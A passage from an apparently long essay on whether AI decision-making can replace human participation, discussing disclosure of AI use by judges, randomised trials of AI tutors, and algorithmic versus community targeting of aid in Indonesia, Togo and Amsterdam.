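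These rights do little for people who can't find out who decided their case. Some judges volunteer the information, as a British tax judge did in 2025 when he disclosed that he had used AI to summarise documents, according to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*. But Webber Wentzel reports that judges in England and Wales generally don't have to say how they prepared a judgment, and that New Zealand's guidance expressly tells judges they need not disclose their use of a chatbot. The Council of Europe's non-binding guidelines, issued in December 2025, give parties a right to know which parts of a ruling AI helped to produce. South Africa's draft policy would reportedly require judges to disclose any material contribution by AI. In *FJL v TGO*, Opperman had an undisputed list of false citations but could not establish whether a machine had written them.

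## Education: what students learn when AI does the work

Education differs from health and justice because its result is a change in the student. An AI can give a patient a prescription or a litigant a judgment, and the litigant can win her money without knowing who or what decided her case. But a student who hands in a flawless AI-written essay on the causes of the First World War knows no more about the war than she did before. So far, nobody has found a way to give students an understanding of history except by getting them to read, write and argue about it.

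With present methods, then, participating helps students develop. People sometimes conclude from this that knowledge acquired without any activity would not be education at all. That is a much stronger claim, about what education is, and testing it requires some imagination.

### Learning Portuguese overnight

Imagine that surgeons could implant knowledge. Ruth spends four years learning Portuguese through evening classes, embarrassing conversations in shops and a summer in Porto. Her sister Maya has an operation and wakes up the next day speaking it just as well. She understands jokes, forms new sentences and can explain the subjunctive. The sisters are an outcome-matched comparison because they know Portuguese equally well, but only Ruth did anything to learn it.

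It would be odd to deny that Maya knows Portuguese. If effort were part of knowing a language, children in Lisbon would know Portuguese less well than Ruth does, because they learned it more easily. Maya has missed the summer in Porto and can't be proud of her Portuguese as Ruth can. An objective-list theory may count both as losses, but they are losses of experience and achievement rather than knowledge, and Maya has four spare years to make up for them.

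Chemistry is a little harder. If Maya simply woke up certain that salt consists of sodium and chlorine, she would be like a student who had memorised the answers. The implant would also have to give her a grasp of the evidence, so that she could say which experiments support the theory and what result would make her doubt it. She could then do whatever Ruth could do with a chemistry degree. (It had better not give her memories of experiments she never did, because she would then be wrong about her own life, like the user of Nozick's experience machine.)

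The implant has a more serious problem with subjects in which students are supposed to make up their own minds. To prepare an implant on medical ethics, its designer has to decide whether Maya should wake up in favour of assisted dying, whereas he has no such decision to make about the Portuguese for "bread". If he includes an opinion, she will hold his view as firmly as if she had thought it through. If he includes only the arguments, she still has to weigh them, which is a large part of the work in an ethics course. He could try to predict the opinion she would have reached after a term of seminars, but that may depend on who else attended. Participation has a target-setting role here, so the surgeon has no complete result to install.

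The claim that implanted knowledge would not be education therefore seems wrong for languages and chemistry but much more plausible for ethics. Schools teach both kinds of knowledge, often in the same lesson.

### Practice with a chatbot in Turkey

AI can do the exercises from which students are supposed to learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) describes an experiment in which Turkish secondary-school students practised mathematics, some of them with AI. The experiment had nearly 1,000 students in three groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton. One group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. Another could also use a plain chatbot similar to ChatGPT. The third had a tutor version, made with input from teachers, that gave hints rather than answers.

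KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than those without AI, and students with the tutor version solved 127 per cent more. On a later test without the chatbots, students who had practised with the plain version scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had one. The safeguards in the tutor version largely removed this harm, but the extra correct answers in practice did not lead to better marks.

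The practice scores are misleading. For example, a student who would solve 40 of 100 practice problems with a textbook and later score 60 on the test would solve 59 problems with the plain chatbot but score only about 50 on the test. A teacher who saw only her worksheets would think she was improving. She might think so too, since PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports a mismatch between how much students thought they had learned and how they performed. Students often copied the chatbot's answers, including the wrong ones, without understanding them.

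Unrestricted help doesn't always do this. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good scores. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after reading on their own, and some could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. These students may have used the AI to understand the material because the exam rewarded understanding, whereas the Turkish students could finish a practice sheet without understanding the material.

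### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary teaching. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers schools in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers remedial mathematics in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) covers undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Researchers measure effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of about 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of her year to the 60th percentile.

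| | Students | AI tutor | Use | Effect of offering the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 12 schools | Gemini, in mathematics lessons for eight weeks | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Weaker pupils in 18 middle schools | Khanmigo, beside practice exercises for two school years | Median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
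| Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors | A GPT-4o assistant on the course website for one semester | About 15% ever used it | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

Google and Fab AI ran a trial in Sierra Leone, randomly choosing half the mathematics classes in each school and grade to use Gemini, Google's AI model. Teachers planned the lessons, had pupils use Gemini in pairs on a shared device, and then led a class discussion. Of Gemini's messages, 76 per cent contained a guiding question and 2 per cent gave a direct solution. Ghahramani (2026) also reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that the share of pupils' questions aimed at building skills rose from 68 per cent in the first week to 90 per cent in the last.

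The average gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The other classes had their usual lessons, so some of the gain may come from pair work and the novelty of tablets. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The effect was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation in a pupil's starting score, which implies a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who began one standard deviation above the average and 0.06 for a pupil who began one below.

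In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to use Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, in remedial sessions that pupils already attended. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, asks questions instead of giving answers. Although 96 per cent of pupils tried it, the median pupil wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

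The gains were about what Khan Academy seems to produce without an AI tutor. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, founder Sal Khan prefers the figure of 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. But that figure also combines the effects of the tutor and the practice, so it doesn't show that the tutor helped.

The Maryland result is the most alarming and the hardest to believe. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that Liu randomly assigned 15 of the 30 instructors to add the assistant to their classes. Students in those classes participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. In sections of the same course, participation fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in final grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to go to university.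 Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29, which was not significant at the 5 per cent level.

The education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, objects that only about 15 per cent of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 per cent of those had a single session. If it had affected only its users, each of them would have had to lose roughly 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 per cent. Something else probably lowered the grades. Perhaps students whose instructor offers an AI assistant feel freer to use ChatGPT for their coursework. With only 15 instructors in each group, chance may also have put more of the strict markers in the group with the assistant.

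### Why the results differ

The trials compared AI with different alternatives and gave students different reasons to use it. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, a teacher told pupils when to use the AI and what to use it for. In Tennessee, many pupils in the comparison group already had other practice software, and pupils given Khanmigo could ignore it. In Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it to them. About 74 per cent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 per cent asked for feedback on their own work.

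A larger university trial found a clear benefit. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The trial covered 7,200 students and randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. Scores in exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 when they compared students. They also compared each class with earlier terms of the same course taught by the same instructor, so a strict marker would not have distorted the result, as one could have in Maryland.

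Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own students, and contrast their approach with tools that researchers or universities impose. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Maryland instructors could also choose their assistant's course materials and mode. But Li and colleagues made every instructor write down in advance how the AI should help, and most of the resulting tools prompted students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before giving them an answer. The trial was too small to show which designs worked.

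In all these studies, students seem to learn only when they do the work themselves, but they may not need a human tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) found that people studying material from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate courses, made equivalent gains with AI and human tutors. Young children may need a person mainly to get them started. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half the primary-school pupils given an AI literacy tutor to use by themselves never used it, although their schools had reserved time for it. The rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Human tutors who sat with pupils and encouraged them raised usage by a few minutes, but it stayed low.

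Few studies can yet show how AI affects learning. In November 2026, the Stanford AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* counted 52 school studies that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies of AI for students took place in American schools, where the March review had found none. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the 52 came from a collection of 1,686 papers, so about 97 per cent of the research could not show cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

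Pooling the studies hasn't solved the problem. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in research combining many studies of AI in education. All of that research was favourable to AI. The economist David Deming has read more than 75 individual studies, most of them randomised trials (*The education of an AI skeptic*, 2026). In January he could find only a few good studies, which showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning. Later studies have given him "some cause for optimism".

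### Learning what AI can already do

More trials will give better estimates of how much algebra students learn with an AI tutor, but they won't show whether students should learn algebra if they will always have an AI to do it for them. If the only reason to learn it were that AI makes mistakes, learning it would become less worthwhile as AI improved.

In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Kai Yao (2026), a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, looks for a reason to learn that will still hold as AI models improve. Yao imagines an AI that carries out any specified task perfectly. A school could tell it to maximise test scores, curiosity or preparation for citizenship, but it couldn't settle which aim was right. People would still have to set goals, give reasons for what they do with AI's work, challenge its decisions, and refuse or change arrangements that harm them. They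 would also need occasions to practise judgement with others. Yao argues that people have to learn to do all this, and that they may stop learning it if AI keeps giving them finished work.

The danger is hard to see because the work looks better than before. A student hands in a fluent essay but can't explain its main point, or an official issues a correct decision but can't say why the rule exists. Yao calls this "capacity dissolution" and distinguishes it from the ordinary loss of a skill. Someone who forgets how to do a routine calculation has lost little if she still knows what it is for and when to doubt the result. Schools should therefore check whether students can defend their essays and apply the ideas to a new case, which matters more than whether they used AI.

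Yao also thinks that people can learn some things only by taking part. Junior doctors learn to handle uncertainty in case conferences, and students learn in seminars how their reasons have to change when somebody objects. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how people acquire abilities, so an implant that gave people the same abilities would refute it.

Yao's wider argument assumes that the perfect AI has no authority to choose ends or answer for results, so it will do little to persuade someone who would gladly let an AI choose a school's aims as well. Yao also accepts that a society can divide the necessary abilities among teachers, lawyers, officials and citizens instead of teaching everyone everything, as long as the people affected by a decision can get reasons for it and have it changed. That could justify a much shorter curriculum than most schools have now.

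### Skills that nobody needs

Many skills have disappeared without much regret, including Yao's examples of grinding grain, navigating by the stars and using logarithm tables. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates describes a king who warns that writing will make people forgetful. The king may have been right, but few people would give up books to improve their memory. A defender of the Turkish chatbot could make the same argument about its users' test scores. If students will have AI for the rest of their lives, a test without it measures something they may never need, and they could spend the hours now used for long division on music or sleep.

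This reply is convincing for skills that aren't needed to learn or do anything else. But a pupil who can't estimate that 19 × 21 is about 400 won't notice her mistake if she types an extra zero and gets 3,990. Doctors similarly need some skill to check an AI's work, and mathematicians have to decide how to train students when AI can prove the theorems beginners used to practise on. However, a long apprenticeship is hard to justify if its only purpose is to catch mistakes that AI has almost stopped making.

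People also learn things that have no economic use. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but millions of people still study openings. Adults learn Latin or join a choir because they like it or think it worth doing, so they have no reason to stop when machines get better at it.

Schools, however, make children learn things whether they like it or not. It is hard to justify making a bored twelve-year-old practise fractions if nobody, including her, will ever need her to use them. The best reason is probably that she can't choose a life she has never heard of, any more than the orphan monk could, and she won't find out whether she likes mathematics without doing some. That justifies a serious introduction to the subject, but not making her study it until she is sixteen.

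### Talking to classmates

A class would still have a reason to meet even if every student had an implant. If Maya's classmates all woke up knowing every argument about assisted dying, they could be better prepared to discuss it, but they would still have to talk to each other to learn what the others thought. They would have to answer people who disagreed with them, and together they might arrive at a view that none of them had held before.

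A chatbot can object to a student's opinion as sharply as any classmate, and Yao welcomes this as a way to help students prepare. But what the student says matters to a classmate whose grandfather is dying, and each may change the other's mind. The chatbot may be the better trainer if education is meant to produce people who can live with those who disagree with them. If education also consists partly in working things out with other people, a student who has argued only with machines has missed some of it, even if she argues brilliantly.

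Exam scores would not show this loss. In Li and colleagues' trial, where scores rose, about a quarter of the instructors who used AI noticed changes in how students sought help from people. One said that fewer students emailed about course logistics or came to office hours. Some of those visits were presumably just about deadlines and are no loss, but others may have begun with a deadline and turned into a conversation about the subject.

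### The restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

Schools have to decide how to handle AI before these questions are settled. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students.

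The Turkish experiment is a good reason to keep plain chatbots out of mathematics practice, but a general ban also excludes AI tutors that ask questions and withhold answers. The pupils who gained in Sierra Leone were in grades 7 and 8, which are middle-school grades in New York. But Tennessee is probably a better guide to American schools. The gain there was about 0.07 standard deviations a year, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. Since pupils seem to gain about as much from the same practice without an AI tutor, they may lose very little from a year's ban.

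The bans have less influence over what pupils do at home. A thirteen-year-old in New York can still paste her homework into a plain chatbot, which is close to what harmed the Turkish students, and her teachers can't show her in class how to use it better. A moratorium also produces no evidence about the tutors it excludes. If Los Angeles let a randomly chosen group of schools use an AI tutor for a year and compared their pupils' results with those of other schools on tests taken without AI, it could better judge when to end the ban.

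## Equality: choosing who receives aid by algorithm or by neighbours

A government that can afford to help only some of its poor has to choose whom to help. An AI might choose more accurately than officials or neighbours do. Whether that would make people more equal depends on which of two ideas of equality one has in mind.

Distributive equality, the more familiar idea, means that people have equal shares of whatever matters, such as income, healthcare or opportunities. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defended the other idea, relational equality, in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). On her view, people are equal when they relate to one another as equals, so that nobody has to grovel or counts as an inferior. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends cheques to unlucky people, with letters explaining that the money compensates them for being stupid or ugly. The letters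 would be insulting even if the amounts were exactly right.

An AI could in principle equalise what people have without their participation. If it controlled every bank account, it could equalise their money overnight. It couldn't create relational equality this way, which consists in how people treat one another. More money may give a farm labourer the courage to stop stepping off the path when the landowner walks by, but the two are not equals until they both behave differently.

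However, this shows only that people have to treat one another as equals, not that they have to help run an aid programme. A woman can respect all her neighbours and still prefer a computer to decide which of them receives aid. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, offers a reason to involve people in such decisions. Following the philosopher Nancy Fraser, Ahn separates the distribution of resources from recognition, which is respect for people's identities, and representation, which is a say in decisions. A hiring program might recommend applicants from every group at the same rate, although applicants can't correct its results and disabled people had no chance to help develop it. The shares are then equal, but some people set the standard and others only have to meet it. (If an AI set every standard, everyone would be in the second group, like the subjects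 of a kindly master.)

### Ranking households in 640 villages

Many governments can't look up who is poor, because most poor people work informally and have no record of their earnings. Indonesia had this problem with a national cash programme it launched in 2005. The World Bank estimated that 45 per cent of the money went to households that weren't poor and that 47 per cent of the poor got nothing. After protests about the lists of recipients, more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

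For *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the Indonesian government to compare three ways of choosing aid recipients. They randomly assigned 640 villages to the three methods and used one neighbourhood per village, averaging about 54 households. Each chosen household received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage.

In a third of the villages, officials went door to door and recorded 49 facts about each household, such as its type of roof, whether it owned a motorbike and how much schooling its head had. A formula then predicted each household's consumption per person from these facts.

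In another third of the villages, residents ranked every household at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the richest household and the other for the poorest. He held up two cards, each with a household's name, asked which household was better off, and hung the cards on the string. He then added the other cards one at a time. In the remaining villages, residents held the same meeting, but officials then visited the households at the poor end of the string and used the formula to choose among them.

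The government defined poverty as consumption of less than about $2 a day per person, adjusted for local prices. A survey company had measured the consumption of a random sample of households before the experiment, so the researchers could count how often each method left out a poor household or included one that wasn't poor. Their estimates imply these averages:

| | Formula | Neighbours | Mix |
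|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Complaints in the comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the neighbourhood head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Cost per village, including residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

The neighbours made slightly more mistakes than the formula, though the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Most of the extra mistakes involved households close to the poverty line, and the neighbours identified the very poor about as well as the formula did. In a simulation, payments of about $10 a month cut the poverty rate from 33.9 per cent to 31.5 per cent with the formula and 32.0 per cent with the neighbours. The difference between the two methods was not significant.

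Residents nevertheless much preferred the neighbours' choices. When the researchers interviewed residents in Central Java afterwards, 57 per cent of those in villages that used the formula said a poor household was missing from the list, compared with 38 per cent in villages where neighbours had chosen.

Combining the formula with a neighbours' meeting led to as many mistakes as letting the neighbours choose, drew more complaints and cost the most. This is surprising because people in the experiments on judges were happy with a combination of human and algorithm. But in those experiments the human judge made the final decision, whereas in the mixed villages the formula could override the meeting's choices.

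### Why the neighbours chose differently

To test whether local leaders steered the money to their families, the researchers invited everyone to half of the meetings and limited the others to at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head. The error rate was the same in both kinds of meeting. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive money when neighbours chose than when the formula did.

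Residents may also have got tired, since the average meeting lasted about 1.7 hours. The researchers had shuffled the cards, so they could compare households ranked early and late. At the neighbours' meetings, the chance of a mistake was 5.6 percentage points lower for the first household than for the last. If that chance rose steadily during the meeting, the neighbours started about as accurate as the formula and got worse. But this estimate is imprecise, and in the mixed villages the order made no difference, even though the error rate was as high as at the neighbours' meetings. Tiredness probably explains only part of the gap.

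The neighbours had some information that the formula lacked. Their opinions of a household helped to predict its consumption even after the researchers accounted for everything in the formula.

Alatas and colleagues conclude that villagers had a different idea of poverty. Before the experiment, the researchers had asked some residents to rank one another in private and to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The neighbours' lists matched the private rankings better than the formula's lists did (a correlation of 0.75 against 0.51), which is unsurprising because neighbours produced both. The ladder is better evidence, and there the correlation rose from 0.34 with the formula's lists to 0.45 with the neighbours', so the neighbours' lists came closer to how poor residents felt they were.

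The rankings also suggest what villagers cared about. Among households with the same consumption per person, the meetings placed widows about 11 points lower on a scale of 100 and relatives of local leaders about 5 points higher. This makes sense if poverty includes insecurity. A widow and the village head's cousin may eat equally well this month, but the cousin can borrow from his family when the harvest fails. If that is what the villagers had in mind, choosing the widow was a mistake only by the government's definition. (The researchers can't completely rule out that villagers used widowhood as a rough sign of low consumption and gave it too much weight.)

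Even so, not every village may need to hold a meeting. Daytime meetings drew more women and small meetings consisted mostly of leaders, but all the meetings produced similar rankings, so the villagers' idea of poverty seems to be widely shared. A government could hold meetings in a few hundred villages, train a model to imitate the results, and use the model everywhere else. Participation would then be limited to setting the model's target in those few hundred villages, at least until people's idea of poverty changed.

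### Satisfaction with the list or with the meeting

Villagers might be less content with the imitation. About 48 per cent of households attended the open meetings and 18 per cent the restricted ones, but satisfaction was no higher where more people had attended, so attending in person doesn't seem to have mattered much. People may have been satisfied because the list was better, or because they knew somebody local had made it.

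Alatas and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. Satisfaction didn't depend on how closely the neighbours' list resembled the one the formula would have produced, which suggests the local process mattered. But residents also wanted to change fewer names on the neighbours' list than on the formula's, which suggests they thought the neighbours' list was better. A study could separate the two explanations by having a model reproduce the neighbours' list exactly. If villages that received the list from the model complained more than villages that had met to choose the names, the extra complaints couldn't be about who was on the list.

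An average satisfaction score may also hide how the meeting felt to the family ranked poorest. The facilitator read the finished ranking aloud, so this family heard their neighbours agree that nobody was poorer. Anderson's objection to the State Equality Board's letters seems to apply here too. A formula at least lets a family receive money without the whole neighbourhood discussing its circumstances.

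### Phone records in Togo

The Indonesian formula required officials to visit every house, which was impractical in Togo when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. The country had no register of poor households, and its latest census, from 2011, did not record household wealth. In April the government launched Novissi, a programme that paid people about $10 every two weeks through their phones. It began with informal workers around the capital, whom the government could identify from the occupations listed in the voter register.

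Later that year, the government used a method described in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) to reach the rural poor. It used machine-learning estimates based on satellite images to select the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. The researchers surveyed 8,915 phone users in these areas, matched their answers to their phone records, and trained an algorithm to predict poverty from patterns of phone use. They used its scores to choose recipients. The programme had enough money for the poorest 29 per cent.

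The algorithm missed 53 per cent of the people it was supposed to find, while the other methods available to the government missed between 59 and 78 per cent. Choosing informal workers again would have been worse than a lottery, which would have missed about 70 per cent. But older methods do better in countries with a full register of households. In a simulated national programme, the phone algorithm missed 50 per cent of the poorest people, while a well-calibrated formula like Indonesia's missed 37 per cent.

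For the rural programme, Aiken and colleagues couldn't measure consumption over the phone, so they checked the algorithm's choices against a separate formula that estimates who was poor. That formula explains about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption, so some of the algorithm's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the formula.

Many poor people also never got as far as being scored by the algorithm. About 87 per cent of adults were registered to vote, as the programme required. About 40 per cent of voters in the eligible areas tried to sign up, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these losses were independent of one another and of the algorithm's errors, the programme reached about 12 of every 100 people it was meant for (0.87 × 0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47), and a perfect algorithm would have raised this only to about 25.

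Among phone users, the algorithm was not systematically more likely to miss women than men. But in a 2018–19 survey, only 33 per cent of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of rural men. An audit of the algorithm alone would have found it fair to women, even though many of them had no way to apply.

The method also goes out of date quickly. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the algorithm lost nearly all its advantage over choosing recipients by where they lived. To use it now, a government would need a new survey. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* describes the method as useful when up-to-date census data are unavailable. Aiken and colleagues don't want it to replace formulas or community rankings.

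### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A wrong score could deprive someone of a payment in Togo, while in Amsterdam it could lead to an investigator visiting their home. The city had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the government resigned over the scandal in 2021, while Amsterdam was developing its own model.

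The city's model, Smart Check, was supposed to pick out the welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants without warning, yet they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the errors. Its staff chose a type of model whose predictions people can understand. They limited it to 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. They also consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias.

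To test for bias, they first had to decide what it was. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version of the model, which work out as follows for 1,000 applicants from each group:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged for investigation | 346 | 530 |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
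| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The second row suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants, because the model wrongly flagged more of them. The third row suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be wrong. If one group's applications need investigation more often, making the model fairer by one measure tends to make it less fair by another. The city chose to equalise the second row, because a needless investigation harms the person investigated. A computer can calculate every row, but it can't work out from the numbers which row matters most.

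When staff tried the model on recent applications, people of non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those of Western nationality to be wrongly flagged. To correct this, staff gave some past cases in the training data more weight and others less. The gap nearly disappeared, but the model became less fair to full-time parents.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed a closer look. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. According to the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, staff checked each flag and a person made the final decision on every application.

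According to Lighthouse Reports, the model probably produced the extra flags because the city set its threshold too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias. The project's manager wanted another year to work on it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, after the city had spent roughly €535,000.

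### The benefit recipients who objected

Amsterdam's Participation Council, made up of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, represented the people Smart Check would score. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. Its comments persuaded them to use fewer facts about applicants and to leave out age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It called the model disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

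When only 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent, most of a model's fraud flags can be wrong even if it catches most of the fraud. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 24 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the honest applicants. It then flags about 49 honest people, so about two in three flags are wrong. Smart Check looked for all serious errors, which are more common than fraud, so its flags could have been right more often.

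A more accurate model would resolve that objection, but the council's members also thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They worried about benefits that lagged behind prices, having to document every change in their lives, and officials who distrusted them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. The city's bias tests could never have led to that suggestion, because they measured only how well the model performed its assigned task.

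A further objection, from relational equality, is that even a perfect Smart Check would have treated everyone who asked for help as a possible cheat. If the city scored the poor but trusted its contractors, the poor could reasonably complain about unequal treatment. They would have less reason to feel insulted if the city checked contractors' invoices in the same way.

Stopping the pilot didn't make the system fair either. The city went back to its caseworkers, who, according to its own tests, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that going back to them was also a decision. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says it is almost impossible to completely prevent discrimination in algorithms. The same is surely true of caseworkers, and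 it is easier to run a thousand test cases through a model than through a person.

The Participation Council had little power over Smart Check. The city went ahead despite the council's letter, and ended the project only after the pilot had gone badly. Members of the elected city council learned of the project in March 2023, when the pilot was supposed to begin. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city's guidance on involving residents, published by openresearch.amsterdam, praises the Participation Council's "valuable input" on Smart Check but doesn't mention that it wanted the project stopped. In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. The city's notice, which doesn't mention Smart Check, said that an evaluation had found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and promised a new arrangement (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

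### What participation costs

People are seldom paid for the time they spend participating. In Indonesia, residents' time added about $45 to the cost of choosing recipients in each village. About 16 households per village received $3 each, or $48 in total, so the residents' time was worth nearly as much as the aid. If the programme had paid each household $10 a month for a year, the same meeting would have cost about 2 per cent of the aid. A meeting is therefore hard to justify for one small payment, but adds little to the cost of a large programme unless the government wants residents to meet again every few months.

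Local leaders may also steer aid to themselves or people close to them. Alatas and colleagues found no sign of this, but the aid in their experiment was only $3, and a village head would have much more reason to cheat for $120 a year. They also warn that people may learn to manipulate the community rankings over time. People can manipulate algorithms too. Aiken and colleagues considered a simpler rule that would pay whoever spent least on calls and texts, and noted that people might learn to exploit it if the government used it repeatedly.

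The burden of taking part probably falls hardest on the poor. A salaried teacher can spend an afternoon at a meeting, but a day labourer loses wages by going, and a mother with three small children may not be able to go at all. Novissi's sign-up required some reading and several attempts, which are harder for people with little schooling. An AI that found poor people and paid them without an application would spare them work that few of them would miss.

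The burden of applying can help the government direct aid to poorer people. In *Targeting the poor*, a later report on another Indonesian experiment, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues found that letting people apply for aid themselves reached poorer recipients than the formula did, at a lower administrative cost. A likely reason is that people who don't need the money don't bother to apply. But this shifts some of the work of selection onto the poor, and someone too ill to apply gets no aid.

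These burdens matter to anyone who cares about relational equality. If poor people have to attend meetings, explain their circumstances and wait for their neighbours' verdict, while richer people receive tax relief without discussing it with anyone, the programme treats poor people as inferiors, even if its organisers call this participation.

### Enough money for everyone

Governments choose which poor people receive aid because they don't have enough money for all of them. Aiken and colleagues simulated a budget of $4 million for the 154,238 people who registered for the rural programme in Togo. Dividing it equally would have given each person about $26, while limiting it to the poorest 29 per cent would have given them about $89 each. Every selection method they simulated did more good than equal payments, as long as the number of recipients was well chosen.

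If AI made a country rich enough to pay everyone a decent income, most of this selection would be unnecessary. Nobody would have to hang a neighbour's name on a string, and a city could stop searching for cheats because everyone would receive the same payment. This may be the best case for equality without participation, because it would remove some humiliations as well as poverty. Some selection would remain, since a man who uses a wheelchair needs more money than his neighbour to live equally well, and someone has to decide how much more.

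Even then, equal incomes would not make people equals in Anderson's sense. A widow could receive the same payment as the village head and still not be asked her opinion or invited to weddings. An AI could keep her company and advise her on how to win her neighbours over, but only they could give her equal standing among them.

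## Self-government: villages and cantons where people vote directly

A village can treat a widow and a village head as equals by giving each one vote on where to build the next road. An AI that studied the traffic, floods and harvests might choose a better place for it than the villagers would, but they might miss deciding for themselves. Economists use the term procedural utility for the well-being people get from how a group decides, apart from what it decides.

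Measuring procedural utility takes an outcome-matched comparison. Two studies come close, one in Indonesian villages and one in Swiss cantons.

### Seventeen villages that voted

An Indonesian government programme let each village propose two small projects, a general one and one that only women chose. Normally, a meeting of representatives picked each project from a list that the village's hamlets had drawn up. The villages had an average population of 2,200, and about 48 people came to a typical meeting, most of them officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups. In an experiment described in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, the economist Benjamin Olken (2010) randomly assigned 17 of 49 villages to hold a direct vote instead. On average 807 people voted, or 79 per cent of those eligible.

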